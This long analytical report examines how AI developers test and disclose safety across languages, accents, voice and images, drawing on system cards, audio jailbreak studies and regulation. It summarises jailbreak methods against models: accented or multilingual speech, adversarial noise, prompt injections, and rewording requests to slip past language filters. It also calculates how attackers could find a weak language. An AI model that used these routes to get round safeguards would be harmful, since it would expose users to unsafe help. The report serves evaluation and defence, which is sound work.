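It is easier to justify applying weapons results from text to voice than to images. A photo of a failed experiment can give a model information that the user could not have described, but a spoken technical question usually contains only what the user could have typed. This argument doesn't cover medical advice, because a caller may be hard to understand. OpenAI ran 22 clinical tests in text and noted that someone still had to check whether the results would hold for audio.

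### Risks that text tests could not reveal

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Names the source of a famous quotation, as it should | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The last row combines two kinds of question. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to guess traits that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about those it might reveal, such as accent. Because both kinds share a single score, readers can't tell which kind led to the 16 percent of answers that were wrong. OpenAI gave no results by language for any of these behaviours.

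In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a streaming classifier that ends the conversation if the voice changes. Voice imitation is the only new risk for which OpenAI reported results for English and other languages separately. The classifier caught every meaningful change in OpenAI's tests, and its precision was 96 percent in English and 95 percent in all other languages combined.

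These figures look almost identical, yet OpenAI warned that the system might cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. High precision in a test doesn't rule that out. If half of the test conversations contained a copied voice, precision of 95 percent would mean false alarms in about 5.3 percent of the normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contains a copied voice, the classifier will end about 53 normal conversations for every one it ends correctly. A developer should therefore report the false alarm rate in each language as well as the precision.

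OpenAI did not measure emotional reliance in 2024. It reported only that some early users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, and that the company planned further study.

### GPT-Live and recordings of real users

ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026 (Willison, 2026). By then, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. For GPT-Live, OpenAI built one set of tests from recordings that users had agreed to share and another from synthetic speech. The table gives the percentage of safe responses from Advanced Voice Mode, then from GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users.

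| Category | Real recordings | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96 → 97 | 76 → 97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 74 → 97 | 63 → 97 |
| Mental health | 90 → 90 | 57 → 84 |
| Personal data | 96 → 96 | 90 → 97 |
| Emotional reliance | 88 → 82 | 72 → 91 |
| Self-harm | 89 → 96 | 72 → 98 |
| Hate | not tested | 87 → 100 |
| Gore | not tested | 61 → 97 |

The share of responses that failed the emotional reliance test fell from 28 to 9 percent with synthetic speech but rose from 12 to 18 percent with real recordings. A developer who had tested only synthetic speech would have reported a large improvement. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scored 89 percent on the synthetic set and 78 percent on the real one, where it did no better than its predecessor.

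Something other than the voices themselves may have caused the fall from 88 to 82 percent. OpenAI says that the real conversations were longer and more ambiguous, and that some users kept pushing for an unsafe answer, while the synthetic prompts presented clear risks. It also says that the fall is not statistically significant. By the usual test for two separate samples, a fall of that size would be significant with about 270 prompts, so this set was probably small.

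The sets also favour the new model, because OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally and aimed the synthetic set at known weaknesses. Neither set gives the rate of unsafe responses in ordinary use. In the test on real recordings, OpenAI transcribed each recording and then generated a response, but it doesn't specify whether the model received the audio or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the test can't show any effect of accent or noise.

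OpenAI gives no results by language or accent. It had people test the model "across languages" for risks such as impersonation, speaker identification, distorted audio and voices that sound like a child's, but it didn't name the languages or publish any rates from this work. OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages.

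Much of the argument about catastrophic risk still relies on text evidence. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a stronger model, initially GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged that the voice models alone could not plausibly reach its "High" risk level, and that the stronger model's safeguards would apply to any work passed to it. OpenAI did not test the voice models for self-improvement ability because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

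That argument depends on which model does the delegated work. In September 2026, OpenAI offered the voice model to other developers, with custom voices and telephone connections (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). An update followed in November, and developers can choose which model does the background work, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). A bank's telephone assistant might combine a new voice, a phone line and a different background model. The July tests cover none of these changes, so the bank would need its own evidence.

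### Independent tests of languages, accents and noise

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) compared spoken and typed jailbreak attempts across several models. In German, 12.31 percent of attempts succeeded as audio and 3.92 percent as text. In Portuguese, the rates were nearly equal, at a little over 6 percent. English was the only language in which spoken attempts succeeded slightly less often than typed ones, at 2.02 percent against 2.38. Images of text produced a similar pattern in tests by Derner and Batistič, with little of the harm in English that appeared in other languages. OpenAI's finding of strong transfer from text to audio may therefore hold only for English.

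Mixing languages in speech can weaken refusals further. *SpeechJBB* (2026) covers five well-resourced languages: English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Attacks succeeded most often when the speech was in a language other than English or mixed two non-English languages. Some models with high failure rates also did well on multilingual reasoning tests, so poor understanding doesn't fully explain the failures. Akinode and colleagues had found that adding English to African-language text made models slightly safer on average. The two results are compatible if that improvement came from the English words rather than from the mixing.

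Research on the speaker's voice is spread over many small studies. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the main findings:

- Certain accents noticeably weakened the safeguards of SALMONN, a series of open audio models. Synthetic non-native accents also produced more successful attacks than native ones in the multi-accent study.
- Moderately expressed emotion led to more unsafe answers.
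- Changing the apparent age or gender of the speaker could substantially increase the success of attacks.

These findings conflict with OpenAI's result for 27 English voices. This may be partly because the independent studies mostly involved deliberate attacks, while OpenAI checked whether behaviour stayed consistent on an internal set of conversations. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on a variety of voices.

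The results on noise also seem to conflict. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested two open speech models and found that random noise made little difference. Noise that an algorithm had tuned to get past the safeguards succeeded 79 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92 percent on LLaMA-Omni, although the text models inside them were safe. GPT-4o's testers described conditions closer to a busy street, an echo or a second speaker. Evenly distributed random noise is not much like these, so the random-noise result should not count as evidence about a call from a railway station.

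An early test shows why a voice study has to identify the system behind the app. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) reports attacks on "GPT-4o's voice mode" from May 2024. OpenAI had not yet released the new mode, so the researchers almost certainly tested the older chain with GPT-4o as its language model. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a model that processes audio directly. They also used only three synthetic voices, played from a laptop 10 centimetres from the phone in a quiet room.

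### Why synthetic speech is a narrow sample of callers

A test with 1,000 prompts in one synthetic voice covers only one speaker. OpenAI's 27 voices are a better sample, but still small. Even if they had been a random sample of English speakers and none had received worse protection, up to about 10 percent of English speakers could still receive worse protection, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 voices. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to record fewer prompts from more people.

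Unlike real callers, synthetic callers also don't hesitate, restart sentences, talk over the answer or hold the phone too far away. Even *SpeechJBB*, which goes beyond single languages, used clean speech and left out accents, background noise and spontaneous talk.

Automated voice testing becomes less reliable in low-resource languages. A tester might translate an English prompt into Yoruba, generate speech, and transcribe the spoken answer for a judge model. If each step preserves the meaning 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will succeed only 73 percent of the time. A native speaker who reads a checked prompt aloud and listens to the answer avoids the speech generation and transcription steps, and will also hear a mocking tone or a changed voice that a transcript leaves out.

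### A checklist for adding voice

The table separates a chain of models from a model that handles audio directly because more of the earlier evidence still applies to a chain.

| Earlier evidence | Chain with transcription | Direct audio model |
|---|---|---|
| Text refusal and over-refusal tests | Carry over where transcription is accurate; measure its errors by language and accent | Repeat as speech in every supported language |
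| Known text jailbreaks | Repeat a sample through the whole chain | Repeat as speech, with and without the filters |
| Filters for written text | Carry over to accurate transcripts | Test on transcripts, and add checks of the sound |
| Checks of a complete answer | Carry over if the product can wait | Replace with streaming checks, and measure how much the user hears |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Carry over if the language model is unchanged | Carry over only with a spoken comparison, and for the background model actually in use |
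| Definitions of harm and original prompts | Carry over | Carry over |

Both designs also need new tests:

- Real speakers of different ages and accents in each language, including people who mix languages.
- Background noise, echoes, poor phone lines, interruptions and other people talking.
- Long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, since short synthetic prompts can give a different result.
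- The number of harmless conversations that the safeguards cut off, by language.

A direct audio model needs further tests of whether it copies voices, identifies speakers, infers personal traits or behaves differently when a caller sounds like a child. For either design, the developer should repeat the affected tests after changing the voice, the phone connection or any model in the system.

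## Reading what developers disclose about languages and input types

A system card reports dozens of tests, each with its own scope, so the reader has to check which languages, input types and product version each test covered. Otherwise, seeing seven languages named beside one result can easily lead the reader to assume that every test covered them.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a useful example because it names languages for some tests and not for others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, and the newer model needs its own evidence.

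### One card, test by test

Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests without the extra safeguards that it applies in its products, such as real-time monitoring. It tested the model both without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and with nearly the same system prompt that it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. Where the table gives two results, the first is the one without the prompt.

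| Test | Languages named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | 94.67%, 99.53% harmless |
| Single harmless requests in the same areas | The same seven | 0%, 0.34% refused |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | None | 60%, 94% appropriate |
| Long conversations about child safety | None | 84%, 100% appropriate |
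| Single harmful requests about elections | None | 99.67%, 100% harmless |
| Virology questions with images | None | Score of 0.58 (experts: 0.22) |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | None | 90.3% refused |
| Malicious tasks for an agent operating a computer | None | 85.7% refused |
| General knowledge | 42 in one test, 11 in another | Averages only |

The right entry in an assessor's notes is "unknown", because "none" leaves open whether Anthropic tested in languages other than English. In one new set of conversations, for example, simulated users ask the model to adapt state-aligned messages for new audiences, which could well involve other languages.

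The seven languages were tested only with single requests, the easier kind of test. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, 99.3 percent of answers were harmless without a system prompt. In long conversations on the same subject, the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of the time, plus or minus 14 points. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap between them is not a precise measure, but the model clearly has more trouble with long conversations. A hospital that wants to offer the model to patients in Hindi has a Hindi result only for single requests, and that result is combined with results for six other languages.

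Extending the long conversations to Hindi should not be very expensive, because another Claude model plays the user. Native speakers would still have to check that the simulated user writes the way a distressed person would.

The language lists for capability and safety also differ. Anthropic's knowledge test includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but its harmful-request test does not. Akinode and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.8, gave unsafe answers somewhat more often in all three than in English. Someone who reads only the capability section may infer from the model's wide knowledge in these languages that Anthropic has checked its safeguards in them too.

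Evidence about images can appear in unexpected sections of a system card, so it helps to search the whole card for the word "image" before concluding that a developer did not test any. Anthropic does not mention images in its description of the single-request test. In the section on disordered eating, however, it reports that the model had become more willing to comment on users' health when they shared photos of their bodies, and that the claude.ai system prompt reduced this behaviour. Anthropic gives no rate for the behaviour, so the finding shows that reviewers looked at some images but not how often the model gets them wrong. The virology questions have a score, but it measures capability, not refusal.

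For agents, the scope includes *prompt injections*, the hidden instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan took from public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent of the time with 15. Some competitors may have written their instructions in languages other than English, but readers can't tell from the card how many of the 1,804 attacks did this.

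The same results also depend on a classifier, which can pass requests it detects as risky in cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23 percent of the runs on Gray Swan's benchmark and for 95 percent of the requests in one coding test, so the coding result reported for Fable 5.1 is mostly a result for Opus 4.8. If the classifier recognises fewer risky requests in Korean than in English, Korean users will get answers from a different mixture of the two models, and the English results will not apply to them.

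### What a pooled rate can hide

Anthropic combines the seven languages into one rate. Suppose each language supplied a seventh of the prompts. A pooled rate of 94.67 percent would then fit a model that gives harmless answers 94.67 percent of the time in every language. It would also fit one that scores 98 percent in six languages and about 75 percent in the seventh:

(6 × 98 + 74.7) / 7 = 94.67.

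This is an illustration, not a finding about Fable 5.1. It shows only that the published figure cannot distinguish the two cases.

The pooled rate does limit how high the unsafe-response rate can be in any one language. If *u* is the pooled rate and *w* is a language's share of the prompts, the rate in that language cannot be higher than *u*/*w*, which it reaches if every unsafe response in the test is in that language. If seven languages have equal shares, the limit is 7*u*. The next table gives this limit for the four sets of single requests for which Anthropic pools all its tested languages.

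| Requests | Unsafe, no system prompt | Most possible in one language | Unsafe, claude.ai | Most possible in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 5.33% | 37.3% | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Child safety | 0.10% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | 30.2% | 0.57% | 4.0% |

So pooling matters a lot for some of these results and hardly at all for others. Child safety is fine in all seven languages on this test, however the failures are distributed among them. The claude.ai results are also reassuring. But a company that builds its own product on the model without a system prompt can't rule out a serious weakness in one language from these results.

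These limits apply only to the answers in the test and do not account for sampling error. They also depend on each language having an equal share of the prompts, which Anthropic does not confirm alongside the results. If half the prompts were in English and the other six languages split the rest equally, each of the six would have a twelfth of the prompts. The limit for any one of them would then rise to 64 percent without the system prompt and 5.6 percent with it.

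Anthropic reports the 94.67 percent with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. This margin covers only how far the pooled rate might move with another sample of prompts, not how much the rate differs between languages. If it is an ordinary 95 percent interval, it corresponds to about 3,600 independent answers. Spread evenly, that would be some 520 per language, but only about 32 for each policy area in each language. With no failures in 32 answers, the true failure rate could still be 9 percent. A test of this size could support a table by language, but not a detailed one by language and policy area.

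Anthropic published a card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of that card's appendix, the differences between the seven tested languages were minimal. Fable 5.1 came from the same developer a few months later, so a fairly even spread is more likely than the 98-and-75 pattern, with its weak seventh language. But "minimal" is not a number, and the finding is about a different model. It also can't be extended to Yoruba or Swahili, where independent studies tend to find larger gaps.

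The same summary contains a real example of a weak result that is not visible in the pooled rate. Mythos Preview's overall harmless rate was 97.84 percent, but it failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances. If there were 16 equally weighted policy areas, as in the later card, this area would account for at least 1.6 of the 2.2 percentage points of failure. The weak result was for a topic rather than a language, and readers know about it because Anthropic chose to explain the drop.

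Anthropic has continued to explain changes in its results by topic. It attributes most of Fable 5.1's decline from Claude Opus 5 to illegal substances, and in the later card for Claude Opus 5.5 it again gives that topic as the main reason for a slightly lower rate. Anthropic evidently breaks down its pooled figures. One more sentence giving Fable 5.1's lowest rate among the seven languages would show how far the weakest language falls below the pooled rate.

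### How other developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built from difficult conversations in real use. It names no language in its descriptions of these tests, the image tests or the jailbreak tests. Real conversations probably include many languages, which is an advantage over translated prompts, but readers don't know the proportions. OpenAI built the set, like those in earlier cards, around cases that its existing models handled badly. If its methods for finding them work less well in Hausa than in English, the set will contain too few Hausa failures, and the model will seem to have no problem in Hausa.

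The Astra card has a separate section on images. OpenAI ran the same image tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that Astra generally did better. Astra did worse on hate, but OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, has separate rows for text, multilingual and image safety, which makes the multilingual result easy to find. However, the multilingual row refers only to "multiple languages", and all the rows give changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro instead of rates. The multilingual figure changed by 0.11 percentage points and the image figure by 0.33. A rise in unsafe answers from 0.1 to 0.21 percent would look the same in this format as a rise from 20 to 20.11 percent. The comparison therefore mainly helps customers who already have good evidence about Gemini 3.0 Pro and can use it to see that little has changed.

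| Card | Languages | Images | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Seven named, for single requests | Virology questions; comments on photos of users' bodies | Rates, with languages pooled |
| GPT-6 Astra | None named in the tests described above | Harmful requests combining text and images | Rates by type of harm |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One multilingual row, languages not named | One image-to-text row | Changes from the previous model |

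xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is older than these and hard to compare with them. It reuses a refusal test on serious crimes that xAI introduced in its Grok 4 card, so a reader who wants the full method has to look there as well. Results by language would be especially informative for Grok. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok models were least safe in English, so for them a pooled rate could make the model look safer than it is for English speakers.

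Voice results may be in a separate document. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists Gemini 3.8 Audio separately from Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI wrote a separate card for GPT-Live. A reader who finds no audio tests in a model's main card should check whether the spoken product has its own card.

A citation to a card also needs a date. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and changed it several times that month. It corrected some health results, added information about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and then added an appendix on "dots", a line of agents that run continuously. Anthropic warns that its figures for older models can differ from those in their original cards because it keeps updating its tests. Two figures for the same model may therefore come from different prompts, and comparing them can suggest a false trend.

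### What laws and voluntary commitments require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the languages the model supports and the types of output it can produce. In a short passage of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual, adds that "Output quality varies by language", and states that the model outputs only text.

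That passage is accurate but not very informative. A hospital could not learn from it whether Hausa is a supported language. Even a full list would not show whether anyone had tested the model's safeguards in each language. The duty also concerns types of output, not input, so a developer whose model reads photographs and answers in text can satisfy it by writing "text only", without mentioning the photographs. Large developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law does not require them to say which languages they tested in.

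The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stronger on input types. On its documentation form, developers record which types of input and output a model handles. This information is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. The Code encourages developers to consider making it public but does not require it. Like California's list of languages, the form describes what the model accepts, which may be much broader than what the developer tested.

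The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, grades developers on how much they publish, including basic model properties such as input and output types. A developer can earn credit for disclosing that its model accepts images, whether or not it has measured how the model responds to harmful ones. A high transparency score is therefore weak evidence about the scope of safety testing.

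The New Delhi commitments, which leading developers made at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, come closest to addressing the problem. They include a voluntary pledge to strengthen multilingual evaluation so that models work well across languages and cultures. The pledge is about testing, and a developer could keep it by running tests in forty languages and publishing only the average score, or by testing how well the model answers questions but not what it refuses.

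The kind of pooled result that Anthropic already publishes would satisfy all four of these instruments without much difficulty. A regulator who wanted more could ask developers to report, with each safety result, the languages tested, the number of prompts in each language, and the lowest rate for any language.

### Whether to publish results by language

The best argument against fuller disclosure is that it would show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. A weakness in one topic, such as illegal drugs, is useful only to people interested in that topic, but a weakness in a language could help with any request the attacker can translate. This explains why a developer might willingly publish its model's worst topic but not its worst language.

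Attackers can search for the weak language themselves with automated tests, which take little effort, but they risk being caught. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful requests to test each language and has to test 25 languages to find the weak one. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each request and closing the account, the attacker has about an 8 percent chance of finishing the search undetected. If a published table shows which language is weak, the attacker needs only ten requests and has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected.

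This calculation probably overstates the protection that secrecy gives. Attackers can open several accounts, or begin with requests too mild to attract attention. They can also read academic papers, including one by Akinode and colleagues that reports results for named commercial models. Where outsiders have published such figures, a developer that withholds its own hides little from attackers, but it deprives customers of results from the people who know the product best.

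The argument is strongest for a severe weakness that the developer has just found and not yet fixed, especially one that affects help with weapons. It is much weaker for a difference of two or three points, which is of almost no use to an attacker.

A developer therefore has options between publishing a full table and publishing a single average. It can publish the lowest rate without naming the language, so that readers can see how far that rate falls below the average. It can fix a weakness before publishing the figures. It can also give detailed results in confidence to a regulator, or to a hospital that needs to know only about Hausa. California law allows developers to remove material from their published documents to protect public safety, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The European Code lets them omit from their public summaries details that would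 undermine their safeguards.

Developers also object on grounds of fairness. A table with seven languages and 16 policy areas has 112 entries, and some will look bad by chance. If each entry had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a model that performed equally well across all of them would still produce five or six false alarms on average. Publishing the number of prompts and a margin of error for each language would address most of this problem. Reporting results by language alone would also reduce the table to seven entries.

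The other objection is that disclosure can penalise more careful developers. A company that tests 40 languages and publishes a poor result in one may look worse than a competitor that tested only English. Voluntary disclosure does little to prevent this, which is a reason to apply the same requirement to every developer. Buyers can also change the incentive by treating any untested language as a risk, since a company that publishes a poor result has at least told them which language to avoid.

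## Writing language and input limits into a safety case and enforcing them

Once a developer knows which languages and input types its tests covered, it has to state them in the safety case and decide how the product will handle any others. The statement can be a few lines long, but the limits are harder to enforce because the product has to identify the user's language, often from a few words.

### The same fragment with and without its scope

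Suppose a company has tested an assistant in seven languages and offers it worldwide with text, images and voice. A first draft of its safety case might contain this fragment:

> Claim: The assistant refuses harmful requests from the public.
>
> Evidence: In tests in seven languages, 99.5 percent of its answers to harmful requests were safe. It also passed our safety tests for images and voice.

All of this may be true. But a reviewer can't tell which seven languages the company tested, whether it tested images and voice in any language except English, or what happens when someone writes in Yoruba. A second draft states the scope:

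> We tested single requests to the current version of the app. They were typed in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Mandarin, Spanish or Swahili, each in its usual script, sent as images with English or Arabic text, or spoken in English. Within this scope, we claim that the assistant helps with fewer than 3 percent of harmful requests in each language and input type. Outside it, we make no claim about that rate, but we switch off images and voice and send at least 95 percent of typed messages to a restricted mode.

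The restricted mode answers everyday questions but can't use tools. The next table gives a sub-claim for each group of inputs, with upper limits at 95 percent confidence.

| Input | Sub-claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text in the seven languages | Under 3% unsafe in each | 500 requests per language; worst result 6 unsafe answers (Swahili), so at most 2.4% | Would long conversations give the same result? |
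| Images with English or Arabic text | Under 3% unsafe in each | 300 requests per language; worst result 3 unsafe answers, so at most 2.6% | Did the pictures contain Arabic, or only the typed questions? |
| Speech in English | Under 3% unsafe | 300 requests from 60 speakers; 3 unsafe answers, so at most 2.6% | Did the failures come from speakers with the same accent? |
| Images and speech in other languages | Unavailable | Tests of the app's controls | How does the app detect the language of a recording, or of words in a picture? |
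| Other typed text, including romanised and mixed | At least 95% goes to the restricted mode | 2,000 labelled messages; 84 reached the full assistant, so at most 4.9% | Which languages and scripts get through most often? |

A reviewer should also question the 3 percent. It may be acceptable for insults but far too high for help with weapons, so the company needs to justify it for each type of harm. The restricted mode is another weak point because the company knows how many messages go there but hasn't shown that the answers are safe in untested languages. It can argue only that an assistant without tools can do less damage.

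The Swahili result also needs to be read with caution. The seven languages produced 18 unsafe answers in total. If all seven were equally safe, the worst would still have six or more of the 18 nearly a quarter of the time. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated ten languages with 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10 percent in every language. The best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. A company that spends its whole budget on fixing Swahili may be responding to chance variation.

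The fragment covers one consumer app. Khlaaf argues that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, so a hospital that builds on this assistant can't simply adopt the company's claims.

### Operational design domains on the road and in text

In automated driving, engineers give each condition in the operational design domain a limit that the vehicle can check, such as a top speed or the edge of a mapped area. When the vehicle is about to cross a limit, a system that relies on a human driver signals the driver to take over. A driverless vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, for example by pulling over.

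*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. A monitor estimates the probability that the current situation is outside the domain, and a rule determines whether the agent may proceed. The rule is fixed because random verdicts would make the system hard to audit. Every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses outside it, even if the system can do the task. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. Similarly, an assistant may write fluent Hausa without any evidence that its medical advice in Hausa is safe.

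The comparison with vehicles fails in several ways for open-ended text. A vehicle can measure rain directly, but an assistant has to infer the language with software that works worst in many of the untested languages. Attackers also disguise requests to look like tested inputs, a problem vehicles don't have with roads. One message can also combine tested and untested conditions, such as an English question about a photo of a Yoruba leaflet.

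An assistant also has no reliable equivalent of a car pulling over. If someone writes in an untested language that they have taken an overdose, an assistant that stops responding may do more harm than one that answers imperfectly. The restricted mode therefore needs prewritten emergency messages, which a native speaker can check once for each language.

### Four ways to deal with untested inputs

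A model can accept many more languages than it has been tested in. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude handles most world languages that use standard characters. The performance table on the same page covers 15 languages, including English, and measures knowledge rather than safety. Anthropic advises developers to test the languages that matter for their own products. A developer that finds untested languages or input types can test more of them, argue that the existing safety results apply to them, restrict their use, or openly accept the risk.

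More testing gives the strongest evidence, and test prompts are now easy to produce. *How I Aligned Your Model* used software to build them in 60 languages. Someone still has to check the prompts, because translation can make a harmful request harmless. Kanepajs and colleagues found that this had happened to two of the 19 requests they examined that models had accepted in Latvian.

Arguing that safety results transfer to untested languages takes the least work, but it needs evidence about the particular model. In the 60-language test, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests, but 13.7 percent of its answers to the translated versions were unsafe. For Qwen3.5 27B, 0.5 percent of answers were unsafe in English and 0.4 percent in translation. A buyer who looked only at the English results would have picked Olmo as the safer model. A transfer argument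 should at least predict the results in languages that the developer has tested but not used to build the argument.

A developer can avoid claims it can't support by blocking or restricting untested inputs, as long as the software enforces the restriction reliably. The restriction can apply only to the riskiest functions, for example by disabling tools or medical advice while leaving recipes and translation available.

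Accepting the risk openly makes sense when the stakes are low and the developer has some idea of how large the risk is. If 50 requests in a language produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent. The developer could accept that for everyday questions, name the person who accepted it, and set a date for further tests. Without even a short test, it has no estimate of the risk it is accepting. The people who bear the risk also had no say in the decision, so the developer should at least tell them.

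The best plan for the company in the example is probably to run a short test in as many languages as possible, restrict use in languages with poor results or no test, and accept the remaining risk in the others for low-stakes uses. The company should then run the full tests in languages with many users.

### Identifying the language

The easiest way to enforce a language limit is to instruct the model to answer only in the seven languages. Evidence from a related problem suggests this is unreliable. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models decline requests outside their assigned job, and every model did poorly, although reminders in the prompt helped a lot. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that puts a mathematical upper limit on how often a model answers outside its domain, even under attack. That work concerns narrow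 tasks such as customer support, and nobody seems to have produced a similar guarantee for languages.

Most products would therefore need a separate language identifier. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight identifiers on six collections of text, including a new one of web pages in 109 languages. No identifier had an F1 score above 75 on all six collections, even counting only the languages it supports. GlotLID, one of the best, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web pages.

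Using a large language model to identify the language does not solve the problem. GPT-5 scored nearly as high as GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5), but much lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language was not meaningful. Many chat messages are that short. A product can reduce the problem by looking at the whole conversation or asking people which language they want to use.

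Misidentified text also tends to be labelled as English. The researchers used a simple language identifier to remove stray English from their data, but they had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Nigerian Pidgin, and Irish and Scottish Gaelic because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English. In the example, that kind of error would send a Shona speaker to the full assistant.

Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* that, on a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier systems were nearly 99 percent accurate in native scripts but only just over 80 percent accurate on romanised text. Hindi and Urdu, for example, look completely different in their own scripts but share many spellings in Latin letters. Training only on artificial examples that imitate people's varied spellings raised the F1 score from 74.7 to 85.4,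 and adding romanised text collected from the web raised it to 88.2.

The company in the example tested Hindi only in its native script, so its identifier has to recognise the script as well as the language. Otherwise it will treat romanised Hindi as tested. Anthropic recommends native scripts for Claude, but a developer can't make its users follow that advice.

**Mixed text.** *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested language identifiers on sentences that mix two languages. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, where one identifier named both languages 16 percent of the time. For English and Hindi, no identifier named both even 1 percent of the time. The identifiers often found one of the two languages, but with a strong bias towards dominant ones such as English, so a message in English and Yoruba could easily count as English. This may matter less than it seems, since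 Akinode and colleagues found that adding English to African-language requests made models slightly safer on average.

### How a 5 percent error gets past a block

Suppose the assistant receives a million typed messages a day, 100,000 of them in untested languages or forms, and the identifier misclassifies 5 percent of all messages, either treating tested input as untested or the reverse.

| | Full assistant | Restricted mode |
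|---|---|---|
| 900,000 tested messages | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 untested messages | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The block lets through 5,000 untested messages a day. If one in 1,000 is a harmful request and the assistant helps with 20 percent of those, it gives one harmful answer a day, compared with 20 without the block. That is a large improvement for accidental use, but the block helps much less against an attacker, who can reword a request until the identifier makes a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the block, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64 percent of the time.

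The same error rate sends 45,000 tested messages to the restricted mode by mistake. They make up almost a third of the messages there, because tested messages are much more common than untested ones. A developer that looks only at leaks will miss these errors.

The average can also hide which kinds of message get through most often. Suppose 20,000 of the untested messages are romanised, and the identifier lets through 20 percent of those but only 1.25 percent of the other 80,000. The total is still 5,000, but 4,000 of them are romanised.

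The company needs to measure the leak rate, which is how often the language identifier gives untested text a tested label. It needs to do this for each language and script, using messages like those its users send. A published accuracy figure doesn't measure the leak rate because it also counts errors that don't cause leaks. For example, if the identifier mistakes Tajik for Kyrgyz and both are untested, the message still goes to the restricted mode.

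### Translating before screening

Guard models usually work best in English, so a product can translate each message into English and screen the translation. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the English advantage. It tested guard models and general language models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English. Most systems classified the English versions better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, had a gap of about 15 percent.

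But these figures probably overstate the benefit. Azime and colleagues created the prompts in English, translated them into the African languages and had native speakers review the translations, so the English versions were clean originals. A real product would have to translate a Yoruba speaker's own words, including slang and misspellings, and any translation errors would be passed on to the guard.

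Translation also creates a second version of the request. If the guard reads the translation and the assistant reads the original, they can interpret the request differently, as happens when a voice product screens a transcript. Screening both versions would catch more, but it would also cause more false alarms and a longer wait.

### What guard models cover

Developers of guard models advertise different numbers of languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight languages for Meta's Llama Guard. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a guard trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. Its developers report that it beat earlier open and commercial guards by 5.5 percent.

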